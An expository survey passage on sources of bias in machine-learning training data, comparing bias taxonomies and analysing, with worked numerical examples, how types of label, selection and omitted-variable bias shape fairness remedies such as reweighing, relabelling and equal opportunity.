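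Deleting a sensitive attribute can also harm the people it should protect. Hinsch observes that women cause fewer traffic accidents than men on average but pay the same for insurance when insurers ignore gender. Jung and colleagues cite research in which women reoffended less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model without gender overestimates women's risk. Deletion can also do harm when a feature is measured unequally. If a test gives one group scores that are 10 points too low, a model trained on correct labels can learn to treat that group's 60 as a 70, but only if group membership is among its features.

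Žliobaitė's method for the salary data used the protected attribute in training but not in decisions, an approach she recommends in general. In the University of Helsinki's *Algorithms can be biased if trained on biased data*, she argues that deleting the attribute would help only if no other characteristic correlated with it, and even a person's choice of words may reveal ethnicity.

Her formula for omitted-variable bias shows why that condition matters. If education were unrelated to immigrant status in the salary data, deleting the immigrant column would leave the coefficient of education at 100 and produce

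salary = 750 + 100 × years of education

Her own method gives this same formula when half the people are immigrants, because it replaces the 500 penalty with a constant of −250 for everyone. Deletion is also harmless in her regression if group has no effect on the label once the model accounts for the other features.

Höltgen and Oliver (2025) defend unawareness more broadly in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, arguing that it can reduce discrimination without necessarily reducing accuracy. Different models can predict about equally well, which is called model multiplicity, so a developer may find one that performs well without the protected attribute. Žliobaitė's own figures are consistent with their claim about discrimination, since deleting immigrant status removed most of the discrimination from the predicted salaries.

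Deletion is therefore a reasonable fallback when developers can't obtain the protected attribute, but without that attribute they can't measure how much discrimination remains. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

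## How the taxonomies compare on the same cases

A fault in a dataset can have a different name in each taxonomy, and one name can cover several faults. This is partly because the taxonomies sort different things. Calders and Žliobaitė sort training data by the assumption that fails, while Suresh and Guttag sort harms by the stage of a project at which they arise. NIST's three main categories describe causes of bias in institutions, computation and human thinking.

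| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Can one case have several types? | Does it claim to be complete? | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calders and Žliobaitė | Faults in training data | Yes, though the chapter doesn't discuss it | No | The population on which people will use the model |
| Suresh and Guttag | Stages of a project | Yes, explicitly | No | The people the model will serve or, for historical bias, a set of values |
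| Mehrabi and colleagues | Parts of a loop between users, data and algorithms | Yes | No | Varies by type |
| NIST | Causes | Yes | No, and it says so | Varies by type |

Overlap does little harm when a developer uses a taxonomy as a checklist, because finding the same fault twice only takes extra time. It matters more when researchers compare how common the types are, or when a company reports how many types it has ruled out. Incompleteness also matters, because a dataset that passes every check on a list may still be biased. Suresh and Guttag, for example, added a seventh source of harm two years after publishing six.

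### What the data alone can reveal

An analyst can find missing values by looking for blank cells in the table, and can check whether a group has too few rows by comparing the table with a census. Inspection usually doesn't reveal wrong labels, outcome-dependent selection or missing attributes. It can't reveal historical bias, which depends on what someone thinks the world should be like.

Even an experiment on the finished model may not separate two types. In an audit study, a researcher changes the signs of an applicant's gender and nothing else, then checks whether the model's score changes. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers models that first turn an application into a list of numbers. For a linear model, the average change in score is

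bias = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + …

where s₁ is the average change in the first number when the gender changes, and α₁ is the weight that the model gives to that number. Suppose that making applicants appear female raises the first number by 0.5 and leaves the others alone. If the weight is 4, scores rise by 2 points.

Raters who favoured women could have produced that weight, which would be label bias. Perfectly fair raters could also have produced it, through omitted-variable bias. If women do public service more often, and public service predicts success but isn't recorded in the data, then a variable linked to gender will serve as a proxy for it. The paper concludes that the two biases often cause indistinguishable problems in practice. It offers omitted variables as an alternative explanation for a hiring model's penalty that people usually blame on biased records.

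### Matching the types of 2013 to later terms

The next table matches Calders and Žliobaitė's three types to terms in the later taxonomies. An asterisk marks a term that a taxonomy uses for more than one row. A dagger marks a fault for which a taxonomy has several terms.

| Type of 2013 | Fault | Suresh and Guttag | Mehrabi and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect labels | Prejudiced decisions serve as labels | measurement* | measurement* | measurement*, implicit † |
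| Incorrect labels | Accurate labels have gone out of date | representation* | temporal | temporal |
| Biased sampling | A group has too few members | representation* | representation, sampling*, population † | representation, population, exclusion † |
| Biased sampling | Inclusion depends on group and outcome | representation* | sampling*, self-selection † | detection, survivorship † |
| Incomplete data | A relevant attribute is missing | measurement* | omitted variable | no separate type |
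| No counterpart | An accurate label stands in badly for the intended outcome | measurement* | measurement* | measurement* |
| No counterpart | The data accurately record an unjust world | historical | historical | historical, societal † |

The matches are approximate because the definitions differ in detail. "Measurement" is the least informative term. In the 2019 version of their taxonomy, Suresh and Guttag apply it even to feature sets that omit important factors. A developer who hears only that a dataset has measurement bias doesn't know whether the problem is in the labels, in the features or due to a missing column.

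The bank that learned about incomes from old records shows that one case can fit more than one type of bias. Calders and Žliobaitė call its labels incorrect because the pay gap has narrowed. Suresh and Guttag class outdated data as representation bias, giving the example that data representative of Boston 30 years ago probably won't reflect its population today. Both descriptions are reasonable. The old incomes are correct for the people who earned them, but those people no longer resemble the bank's customers.

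Hinnefeld and colleagues, who recognise only sample bias and label bias, put Simpson's paradox in yet another category, sample bias. They cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, a real case with the same pattern as the invented company with two departments. In their view, gender influenced who applied to each department, and so influenced the sampling.

### Arrest records as a measure of crime

Police records show how much the choice of bias type can depend on the analyst. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug records from the police in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Most of the drug crime in the records was in a few largely non-white, low-income areas, while estimated drug use was spread much more evenly. Lum and Isaac then gave the records to an algorithm that predicts where crime will occur. It would have directed police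 towards Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

Ntoutsi and colleagues cite this study as a case of overrepresentation, with too many Black people in the data on drug arrests. Suresh and Guttag also cite it, but they class the use of arrests to measure crime as measurement bias. A third possibility is that the records correctly describe what the police did.

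All three readings can fit the same events, as an invented example shows. A city has two districts, East and West, each with 1,000 residents, of whom 100 use illegal drugs. The police make 80 patrols in East and 20 in West. They make one arrest for every two patrols, and everyone they arrest is a drug user.

| Reading | What a row represents | East | West | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective sample of offenders | A known drug user | 40 rows, should be 100 | 10 rows, should be 100 | 150 missing rows |
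| Stand-in label for crime | A resident | 40 labelled as users, should be 100 | 10 labelled as users, should be 100 | 150 wrong labels |
| True record of unequal policing | A resident | 40 arrested | 10 arrested | No errors |

The 150 people whom the police didn't arrest are missing from a table of offenders but mislabeled in a table of residents. The city and its police are the same in both cases, so the type of error depends on whom the analyst decides to include in the table.

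The 2013 taxonomy allows either choice. Calders and Žliobaitė give racial profiling as an example of skewed data collection, but they also list the decision to detain a suspect among the subjective labels, which prejudice can make incorrect. Ntoutsi and colleagues use the term detection bias, which fits both tables, when a phenomenon is more likely to be observed in some people than in others. Hinnefeld and colleagues describe a similar problem in schools, which is label bias in their terms. Black and Latinx children are more likely than white children to be suspended for similar behaviour, so a dataset that uses suspensions to measure misbehaviour has biased labels.

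Arrests can also be features. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, used prior arrests and the arrests of friends and family among its inputs. People judged its predictions by whether defendants were arrested again, which is a stand-in for reoffending. If the police watch one group more closely, arrests measure crime unequally across groups, and the features and the label err in the same direction. Suresh and Guttag note that this complicates any evaluation of the tool.

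The third reading suits someone who wants to predict arrests, perhaps to plan how many cells a police station needs. For that purpose the figures of 40 and 10 are right. Anyone who objects to the unequal policing behind them would call the data historically biased. If the police distribute next year's 100 patrols in proportion to this year's arrests, they will again send 80 to East and 20 to West, and will again make 40 arrests in East and 10 in West. Mehrabi and colleagues represent this kind of feedback as a loop.

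Several kinds of information would help an analyst to choose between the readings:

- **How the table was built.** If people without an arrest could have a row, the missing offenders are a labelling problem. If they could not, they are a sampling problem.
- **An independent measure of offending.** If a survey found 100 drug users in East and only 25 in West, the police would have arrested 40% of the users in each district. The arrests would understate drug use, but equally in both places.
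- **Patrol records.** In the example each patrol produces half an arrest in both districts, which suggests that drug use is equally common, provided that officers search equally thoroughly.
- **Court and laboratory results.** These would reveal whether the police arrested innocent people, who would be wrongly labelled in either table.
- **The purpose of the model.** No fact about Oakland can establish whether a column should represent arrests or crime.

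The survey Lum and Isaac used measures drug use independently of the police records, and it is strong evidence that the records don't give a fair picture of drug use. It doesn't show whether the problem is a selective sample or a stand-in label, because either would leave the same offenders out of the records. Surveys can also mislead, since people may hide illegal behaviour, and one group may hide it more than another. For burglary, an analyst could survey victims instead.

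### Images, sound and text

The distinction between a missing column and a badly measured one applies to tables but not to photographs, which have no such columns. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a program to guess which of 12 well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, so the collections were recognisably different. They attributed this partly to selection and labelling, which also affect tables, and partly to two other causes. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits, such as showing mugs with the handle on the right. Negative set bias arises when the pictures without the target object are not varied enough, so that a program learns to tell cars from a few other things rather than from everything that isn't a car.

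Neither of these has to disadvantage a social group. A 2022 survey by Simone Fabbrizzi and colleagues considered social groups in visual data and used three types of bias: selection, framing and label bias. Framing bias concerns how a picture is composed. A collection that shows male doctors treating patients and female doctors smiling at the camera can associate medicine with men, even if it has equal numbers of each and all the labels are correct. The 2013 taxonomy has no obvious type for this.

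Image and audio datasets are often built from one another, so a sampling fault can pass from one to the next. In *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, Toussaint Hutiri and Ding (2022) applied Suresh and Guttag's seven sources of bias to programs that identify people by voice. They studied a popular competition whose data came from YouTube videos of celebrities. The dataset's developers had taken their list of celebrities from a face-recognition dataset, so the selection of people for that earlier dataset determined whose voices the programs learned. Of the 5,994 speakers in the training data, 61% were men and 29% were American, the largest nationality. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding report bias at every stage of development and say it most affected women and people from outside the United States.

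Their study also illustrates an advantage of sorting biases by stage. All 12 entries in a 2013 competition performed worse for women, with an error rate 49% higher on average than for men. Researchers attributed this solely to the training data, which had two men for every woman. The training data may have contributed, but someone checking all seven sources of bias would also have asked about the design of the models and the choice of test recordings.

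The risk of using separate models for men and women also depends on the kind of label. Calders and Žliobaitė showed that such models preserve a university's double standard. In speaker recognition, developers have often built separate models for the two sexes to reduce bias. This is less suspect because the label is the speaker's identity rather than a judgement of merit, so there is no double standard for the models to learn.

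Some of the bias in a program that processes text may come from a dataset the developer never sees, such as the text used to train its word embeddings. In 2020 Deven Shah, H. Andrew Schwartz and Dirk Hovy gave bias in embeddings its own category, semantic bias. Their other three categories were label bias, selection bias and overamplification, in which a model exaggerates a pattern in its training data. A developer could therefore collect a balanced set of job advertisements, label every one correctly and still import a stereotype with the embeddings. Ntoutsi and colleagues make a similar point about images and sound, where a ready-made program often extracts the features, and this extra step makes it harder to trace where a bias began.

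In 2023 Karen Drukker and colleagues identified 29 possible sources of bias in medical imaging. They are listed under five stages, from collecting scans to using the model in a clinic, but many can affect more than one stage. Like NIST's list of 51 types, this one is long, which makes it useful as a reminder but awkward for diagnosing bias.

### Equations that generate biased data

Verbal definitions don't say how large a bias is or what exactly it does to the numbers in a table. Some researchers have therefore written models that generate data with chosen biases, much as Žliobaitė had planned to do. Joachim Baumann, Alessandro Castelnovo and colleagues published one in *Bias on Demand* (2023), which Baumann's thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), reprints. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) uses its equations to simulate lending. Each person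 has a salary R, a city zone and a hidden score that determines whether the person repays. In these equations, A = 1 marks the disadvantaged group. In simplified form, the two equations for salary are

R = N − β_h × A

R_obs = R − β_m × A + error

N is a random amount, and R_obs is the salary in the records. The number β_h sets the historical bias, which is how much less the disadvantaged group is actually paid. The number β_m sets the measurement bias, which is how much the records understate that group's pay. Similar numbers control the biases in the outcome. The researcher can also hide a column to create omitted-variable bias, or drop some of a group's rows to create representation bias.

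The equations make it possible to work out which types look different in the data. Suppose that people who earn €2,000 a month have a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and that the chance rises by one percentage point for every extra €100. The bank compares people from both groups whose recorded salary is €2,000:

| Bias against the disadvantaged group | Recorded repayment, other group | Recorded repayment, disadvantaged group |
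|---|---|---|
| Historical, in salary: employers pay the group €500 less | 50% | 50% |
| Measurement, in salary: the records miss €500 of the group's pay | 50% | 55% |
| Historical, in outcome: other hardships lower repayment by 5 points | 50% | 45% |
| Measurement, in outcome: the bank records some repaid loans as defaults, lowering the rate by 5 points | 50% | 45% |

If bias affects only salary, the bank can distinguish the first two cases, because people whose pay is under-recorded earn more than the records show and so repay more often than expected. The last two cases look identical to the bank. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) notes that historical and measurement bias in the label are mathematically equivalent in the model of Baumann and colleagues, who keep separate numbers for them only to show their different sources. *ProbLog4Fairness* replaces the two with a single number for label bias.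 This simplification is sensible for generating data, but it discards the difference between people who defaulted and people whom the bank wrongly recorded as defaulting.

Combined errors are even harder to detect. If the records miss €500 of the group's pay and the bank also misrecords the group's repayments, the two effects cancel and both groups show 50%. The group's recorded salaries are €500 lower, the same gap as when employers underpay the group. So the bank can't distinguish two errors in its records from a correct record of unequal pay, even though it knows the form of every equation.

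With simulated data, researchers can vary one bias while holding the others fixed, and can check a model against the correct labels, which real datasets rarely contain. But they must assume a particular form for each bias. For example, a fixed deduction of €500 affects everyone in the group equally, whereas real employers may underpay mothers more than other women. If a remedy works on simulated data, it has been shown to work under those assumptions.

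Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, create controllable bias with an agent-based model, which simulates individuals who follow rules. The model represents a loan application process with systemic biases across two groups. Its assumptions are about the process that produces the data table rather than the columns of the finished table.

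### Causal types in medical imaging

A causal diagram requires fewer numbers than a simulation. The researcher states which things influence which, without saying by how much. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, whose final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024, used such diagrams to derive types of bias for medical scans. A disease Z causes visible signs in the scan, X_Z, and leads to the recorded diagnosis, Y. The patient's group A also leaves traces in the scan, X_A, such as skin colour or the marks of a particular hospital's machine. The data are unbiased if these traces add nothing to the signs of disease:

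P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

The condition fails if the diagram contains a path from group to the disease, to its visible signs or to the diagnosis. This gives three types:

| Type | What differs between groups | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence disparity | How common the disease is in the data | Unequal access to skin clinics changes which patients from each racial group appear |
| Presentation disparity | How the disease looks in a scan | Hospitals in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease |
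| Annotation disparity | How the disease becomes a recorded label | A language model extracts diagnoses less accurately from reports in some languages |

The annotation example comes from the later primer by Jones and Glocker. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) expresses the three types as differences between groups in P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | Z).

Some invented figures show why a difference in prevalence violates the condition. Suppose that a shadow appears in the scans of 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. The disease affects 10% of one group and 20% of the other. Among patients with the shadow, the share who have the disease is

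0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50% in the first group, and

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69% in the second.

A model that can recognise the group from the scan will therefore use it. Whether it should depends on why the groups' disease rates differ. Jones and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease, which is more common in older people, so doctors would want a model to take age into account. But if the second group's rate is higher only because its members struggle to reach a clinic until they are seriously ill, the model will overestimate their risk once access improves. Breast cancer can also look different in men and women because of breast density, which is a fair presentation disparity. Jones and colleagues pair each fair example with an unfair one whose data have the same structure, so nobody can tell the two apart from the scans and labels alone.

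These types do not correspond one-to-one with the older ones. Sampling bias is no longer a separate category, because selective inclusion can create any of the three disparities. Underrepresentation is no longer a type of bias at all. If a group has only 50 scans but the condition holds, Jones and colleagues would attribute any extra errors to the model's training, whereas Suresh and Guttag would call this representation bias. An earlier paper from the same research group, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022), instead listed population, prevalence and annotation shift. Population shift covered a dataset in which most patients were white and the groups differed in age.

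The causal approach also led to the finding that the harm from a given label bias depends on how easily a model can recognise the group, which the names of the types would not suggest. Suppose that doctors miss a quarter of the cases in group 1 but none in group 0, and that a certain scan result indicates a true risk of 60%. In the records, this risk appears as 60% for group 0 and 45% for group 1. A model that can identify the groups will learn both figures, and with a cut-off of 50% it will miss the patients in group 1. If the groups are equally large and the model can't tell them apart, it will predict 52.5% for everyone with this scan result and flag patients from both groups.

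Jones and Glocker tested this prediction by relabelling 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative, in 11 combinations of medical dataset and patient attribute. They also scored how well a model could recognise the group, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect. The scores ranged from 0.64 for sex in one collection of eye photographs to 0.99 for sex in one collection of chest X-rays. Where the score was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy the easier its members were to recognise. The non-significant results don't prove that the labels did no harm, but the pattern fits the theory.

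This analysis applies only if the diagram is right. Jones and colleagues assume that the content of a scan divides into signs of disease and traces of group, and they acknowledge that a hidden factor affecting both would be harder to detect and correct. They also concentrate on cases where the disease causes both the scan and the diagnosis. In hiring, the recruiter reads the application before deciding, so the features help cause the label and the diagram needs different arrows. Even in medicine, someone has to find out why the groups differ. If a hospital records less disease in women, it could ask specialists who don't know the original diagnoses to re-examine a random sample of scans from both sexes. If they found many missed cases among the women and few among the men, that would suggest an annotation disparity.

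## How the type of bias determines the remedy in theory

A correction that repairs one dataset can damage another with a similar gap between groups. Favier and colleagues explain why by treating each dataset as a distorted copy of a fair world that nobody can observe. In their framework, a model is fair if it would predict accurately in that world. Whether satisfying a fairness criterion on the recorded data produces such a model depends on how the data became distorted.

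### Mislabelling and omission

Favier and colleagues study two distortions. In label bias, some people have the wrong label. If u_a is the chance that a favourable label in group a becomes unfavourable, and v_a is the chance of the opposite change, then

P_D(Y = 1 | X, A = a) = (1 − u_a) × P(Y = 1 | X, A = a) + v_a × P(Y = 0 | X, A = a)

Selection bias here means that whether a person appears in the dataset depends on their outcome. The labels are right but some people are missing, so the recorded odds of success in group a are δ_a times the true odds.

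The numbers u_a, v_a and δ_a depend on group and true label but not on the features X. For example, a manager who marks down qualified older applicants would have to do so equally often whatever their test scores.

A hypothetical example shows how the distortions differ. A company tests 100 younger and 100 older applicants. In each group, 50 people score high, of whom 40 are qualified, and 50 score low, of whom 10 are qualified. In one version of the records, a manager has wrongly marked half of the qualified older applicants as unqualified. In another, every label is right, but half of the qualified older applicants were never recorded.

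| Recorded as qualified | Younger applicants | Older applicants, mislabelled | Older applicants, some omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 20 of 30 |
| Low score | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 45 |
| Everyone | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 25 of 75 |

Mislabelling halves the older applicants' recorded probabilities, from 80% to 40% for high scores and from 20% to 10% for low scores. Omission halves their odds, from 4:1 to 2:1 for high scores and from 1:4 to 1:8 for low scores.

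### Two assumptions about the fair world

To work backwards from the records, an analyst also has to assume something about the fair world. Favier and colleagues consider two possibilities:

- **Statistical parity:** the groups have the same success rate, P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1).
- **"We're All Equal":** people with the same features have the same chance of success whatever their group, P(Y = 1 | X, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1).

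Both assumptions hold at the invented company. The second differs from Friedler and colleagues' "we're all equal," which is closer to statistical parity.

Combining the two distortions with the two assumptions gives four cases. For each one, Favier and colleagues prove what the recorded data must look like:

| Assumption about the fair world | After label bias | After selection bias |
|---|---|---|
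| Statistical parity | The groups' ranges of possible true success rates overlap | No restriction: any dataset could have arisen this way |
| "We're All Equal" | One group's recorded probabilities are a linear function of the other's | One group's recorded odds are a constant multiple of the other's |

In the first case, the true success rate of group a must lie between

1 − P_D(Y = 0 | a) / max P_D(Y = 0 | x, a) and P_D(Y = 1 | a) / max P_D(Y = 1 | x, a),

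where each maximum is over all values x of the features.

Favier and colleagues illustrate these conditions with two small fictitious datasets about degrees and sex. The table shows how many people have the favourable label:

| Highest degree | D_a, men | D_a, women | D_b, men | D_b, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
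| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 | 50 of 90 | 40 of 90 |

In D_a, every man with a doctorate has the favourable label and no man with only a bachelor's degree does. Random flips among men would have produced exceptions at both degree levels, so the men's labels must all be right, and their true success rate is 45/63 = 5/7. No woman with only a bachelor's degree has the favourable label, so no women have undeserved favourable labels either. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have the favourable label, so deserving women keep their labels at least two thirds of the time. The women's true success rate is therefore at least 10/37 and at most 10/37 ÷ 2/3 = 15/37. The men's rate is above this range, so the groups can't have the same true rate, and D_a can't come from label bias in a world with statistical parity.

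(The proof assumes that deserving people are more likely than undeserving people to get a favourable label. If someone had reversed every man's label, the men's true rate would be 2/7, which does lie in the women's range.)

For D_b, the ranges are [1/3, 5/6] for men and [1/6, 2/3] for women. They overlap between 1/3 and 2/3, so label bias under parity is possible.

Under "We're All Equal", the datasets swap roles. In D_a, women's recorded probabilities are two thirds of men's at every degree: 0 and 0, 1/2 and 3/4, 2/3 and 1. This fits a world in which someone wrongly denied a third of the deserving women. In D_b, men and women have equal probabilities at the bachelor's and doctoral levels but not at the master's level, which no straight line can produce. An analyst therefore must decide what a fair world would look like before identifying the type of bias from the table.

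These tests treat the recorded shares as exact probabilities, which is risky with so few rows. Selection bias under "We're All Equal" requires men's odds of success to be the same multiple of women's at every level of education. At the master's level in D_a, men's odds are three times women's, so men with doctorates should have odds of 6 to 1. All 21 of them succeeded, which has a 4% chance of happening at those odds. Favier and colleagues accordingly call label bias under parity improbable for D_a rather than impossible, and say that their conditions need relaxing before use on real data.

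### Why forcing parity can overshoot

At the invented company, the fair model gives every high-scoring applicant an 80% chance of being qualified and every low-scoring applicant a 20% chance. The developer can't see the fair world, so they check this model on the distorted records.

Mislabelling does not change the features. The records still contain 50 older applicants with high scores and 50 with low scores, so the fair model's average prediction is 0.50 for both age groups. The gap is zero, as in the fair world, so a developer who considers only models without a gap does not exclude the fair model.

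Omission changes the mix of features, because most of the missing people had high scores. The model's average prediction for the remaining older applicants is

(30 × 0.8 + 45 × 0.2) / 75 = 0.44,

against 0.50 for younger applicants. The fair model now appears to breach demographic parity. Suppose that the developer closes the gap by adding 0.06 to every older applicant's prediction. When the company uses the model on real applicants, half of whom have high scores in each group, it predicts an average of 0.56 for older people and 0.50 for younger ones. The correction has overshot and now favours older applicants.

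Favier and colleagues prove that this gap persists however much data the developer collects. It appears whenever the fair world has statistical parity, selection removes proportionally more successes than failures from one group without doing so in the other, and the features carry some information about success. They consider this their most important result. The gap affects in-processing and post-processing methods that try to equalise the model's output, but a pre-processing method may avoid it, depending on how it changes the data.

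### Reweighing and relabelling

Two well-known pre-processing methods come from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Reweighing leaves every label as it is and gives each row a weight that depends on its group and label:

weight = P_D(A = a) × P_D(Y = y) / P_D(A = a, Y = y)

The weight for each combination of group and label is how common the combination would be if group and label were independent, divided by how common it is in the data. In one example, a company accepted four of five men and two of five women. Accepted women get a weight of 1.5, rejected women 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and the rejected man 2. Accepted applicants then make up three fifths of the total weight for each sex.

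The other method, relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes the labels of people near the borderline. A preliminary model ranks everyone by their chance of a favourable label. The method then promotes the highest-ranked rejected members of the disadvantaged group and demotes an equal number of the lowest-ranked accepted members of the other group. The number of changes in each direction is

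M = gap in success rates × size of one group × size of the other / total size.

For the ten applicants, M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1, so one woman and one man swap labels. The swap keeps the total number of favourable labels constant, which suits a bank with a fixed loan budget or a university with a fixed number of places.

Reweighing suits omission better than mislabelling. Applied to the omission records of the invented company, it produces these weights:

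| | Recorded as qualified | Recorded as unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 9/7 | 6/7 |
| Younger | 6/7 | 8/7 |

The weights multiply older applicants' odds by 1.5 and younger applicants' odds by 0.75. For high scores, the odds of 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 both become 3 to 1. For low scores, both become 3 to 16. The two groups' odds now match, but they are too low. After reweighing, the recorded success rate is 3/7 in both groups, although half of each group is qualified. This is because reweighing preserves the overall success rate of the records, which the omission lowered from 1/2 to 3/7.

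Favier and colleagues show that reweighing exactly reverses selection bias if the selection left the overall success rate unchanged and the fair world has statistical parity. At the company, that would happen if half of the unqualified younger applicants were missing too. The remaining error may not matter for a yes-or-no decision, because a model that accepts anyone with a chance above 50% still accepts applicants with high scores (now 75%) and rejects those with low scores (16%). The error does matter if the company uses the probability itself, for example to forecast how many new employees will succeed.

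With the mislabelled records, reweighing again equalises the recorded success rates, this time at 3/8, but a high score now indicates a 55% chance of success for an older applicant and 71% for a younger one, even though their true chances are the same. Weights that depend only on group and recorded label can't undo a distortion that halves probabilities.

Relabelling can add more wrong labels than it corrects, even though it seems the natural remedy for them. For the mislabelled records M is 12.5, which Kamiran and Calders's method rounds up to 13. The method promotes 13 of the 30 older applicants who have high scores but are recorded as unqualified. Only 20 of those 30 are really qualified, and the ranking doesn't separate them from the other 10, so on average about 9 promotions are right and 4 are wrong. The method also demotes 13 younger applicants, all of them qualified. The number of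 wrong labels rises from 25 to about 34, while the gap in success rates almost disappears. A developer who knew that only older applicants had been mislabelled could promote 25 of them and demote nobody, but about 17 labels would still be wrong. In the omission records every label is right, and the method would make 16 of them wrong.

Kamiran and Calders designed their methods for more than one type of bias. Their three motivating scenarios are an employment bureau with prejudiced records, a survey whose interviewers interpret the questions differently, and a bank that uses ethnicity as a proxy for unrecorded family support. In the 2013 taxonomy, the bureau has incorrect labels and the bank has incomplete data. Kamiran and Calders still measure success in every scenario by accuracy on the recorded labels. They admit that this is debatable when the labels are biased, but argue that any alternative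 means guessing whose labels are wrong.

### Accuracy on biased and unbiased labels

By that measure fairness has a price. Kamiran and Calders prove that if a model predicts the recorded labels perfectly, and the overall share of favourable predictions must stay the same, then closing the gap between groups costs at least

2 × (share of one group) × (share of the other) × (gap)

in accuracy. For the mislabelled records, that is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 25 = 12.5 percentage points. But the labels that define this loss are partly wrong.

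In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested what happens when models are evaluated on correct labels. They used simulated data for which they knew both the correct and the biased labels. They generated some datasets from scratch and made others from the COMPAS records by treating the recorded outcomes as correct and adding bias. They then compared an ordinary model with three that aim at demographic parity. One used reweighing, another penalized unequal predictions on the training data, and the third applied that penalty to a separate set of people without labels.

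As the researchers increased the label bias, the fairer models were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary model on the biased labels, as the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy predicts. But they were more accurate on the correct labels, and the difference grew with the bias. *ABCFair* (2024) reports the same reversal on a real dataset about school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels.

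The result depends on the assumption that the correct labels are independent of group. Wick and colleagues also call this assumption "we're all equal", and in Favier and colleagues' terms it is statistical parity. In the original COMPAS records, the groups' outcomes differed, and enforcing parity at first reduced accuracy even on the labels the researchers treated as correct. It improved accuracy only after they had added a lot of label bias.

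Results differed under selection bias, which Wick and colleagues introduced by making favourable examples rarer in the protected group's training data. The ordinary model became unfair to that group, while reweighing and the penalty on the training data overcompensated, making models unfair to the other group. The penalty on unlabelled people kept the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable predictions close to 1. Those people came from the undistorted population, so their mix of features was right. The invented company could likewise apply the penalty to the test scores of a complete list of applicants. Half of each age group on that list has high scores, so the fair model has no gap between the groups, and forcing parity does no harm.

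Favier and colleagues explain the overshoot with their theorem about selection bias. Their account of reweighing is less consistent, since they include it among the methods that overshoot but later write that it specifically addresses selection bias. The experiment by Wick and colleagues doesn't settle whether it does, because they kept label bias at 20% throughout and so never tested selection bias alone. When Favier and colleagues ran their own simulations, reweighing did worse against selection bias than they had expected, and they could only suggest that their type of model responds weakly to weights. Another reason may be that reweighing keeps an overall success rate that selection has lowered, as at the invented company.

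### When equal opportunity finds the best rule

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl ask when a fairness constraint leads a model trained on biased data to the most accurate rule for the true population. At the invented company, the best rule is to accept high scores and reject low ones. This rule misjudges 20% of the people in each group.

With the mislabelled records, a model that minimises recorded errors won't find this rule. Only 20 of the 50 older applicants with high scores are recorded as qualified, so rejecting all older applicants looks better:

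| Rule | Errors on the recorded labels | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accept younger applicants with high scores, reject all older applicants | 45 | 70 |
| Accept high scores in both groups | 55 | 40 |
| Reject everyone | 75 | 100 |

Equal opportunity excludes the first rule, which would accept 80% of the younger applicants recorded as qualified but none of the older ones. The second rule accepts 40 of the 50 younger applicants recorded as qualified and 20 of the 25 older ones, or 80% of each group. It satisfies the criterion even though many of the labels are wrong, because the manager's errors were equally common among qualified people with high and low scores. A developer who imposes the constraint will find this rule, because it makes the fewest errors against the recorded labels of any rule that satisfies equal opportunity on these records. Accuracy on the recorded labels falls from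 77.5% to 72.5%, while true accuracy rises from 65% to 80%.

Blum and Stangl state exactly when this works. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population and e the best rule's error rate. Let k₁ and k₀ be the chances that successful and unsuccessful members of that group stay in the data, and m the chance that a successful member who stays is then mislabelled. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

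(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)k₁(1 − 2m) − e·k₀] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)k₀ − e·k₁(1 − 2m)] > 0.

The first condition ensures that the best rule makes fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone, and the second that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. At the company, r = 1/2, e = 0.2 and nobody is missing, so the first condition reduces to 0.6 − 0.8m > 0. Equal opportunity therefore works as long as the manager mislabels fewer than three quarters of the qualified older applicants. If the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule's error rate is below a third, equal opportunity works for any amount of omission or mislabelling, as long as the data still record some of the group's successful members as successful.

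Other corrections depend more on the type of bias. Equalised odds, a stricter criterion, also requires equal acceptance rates among people with unfavourable labels.

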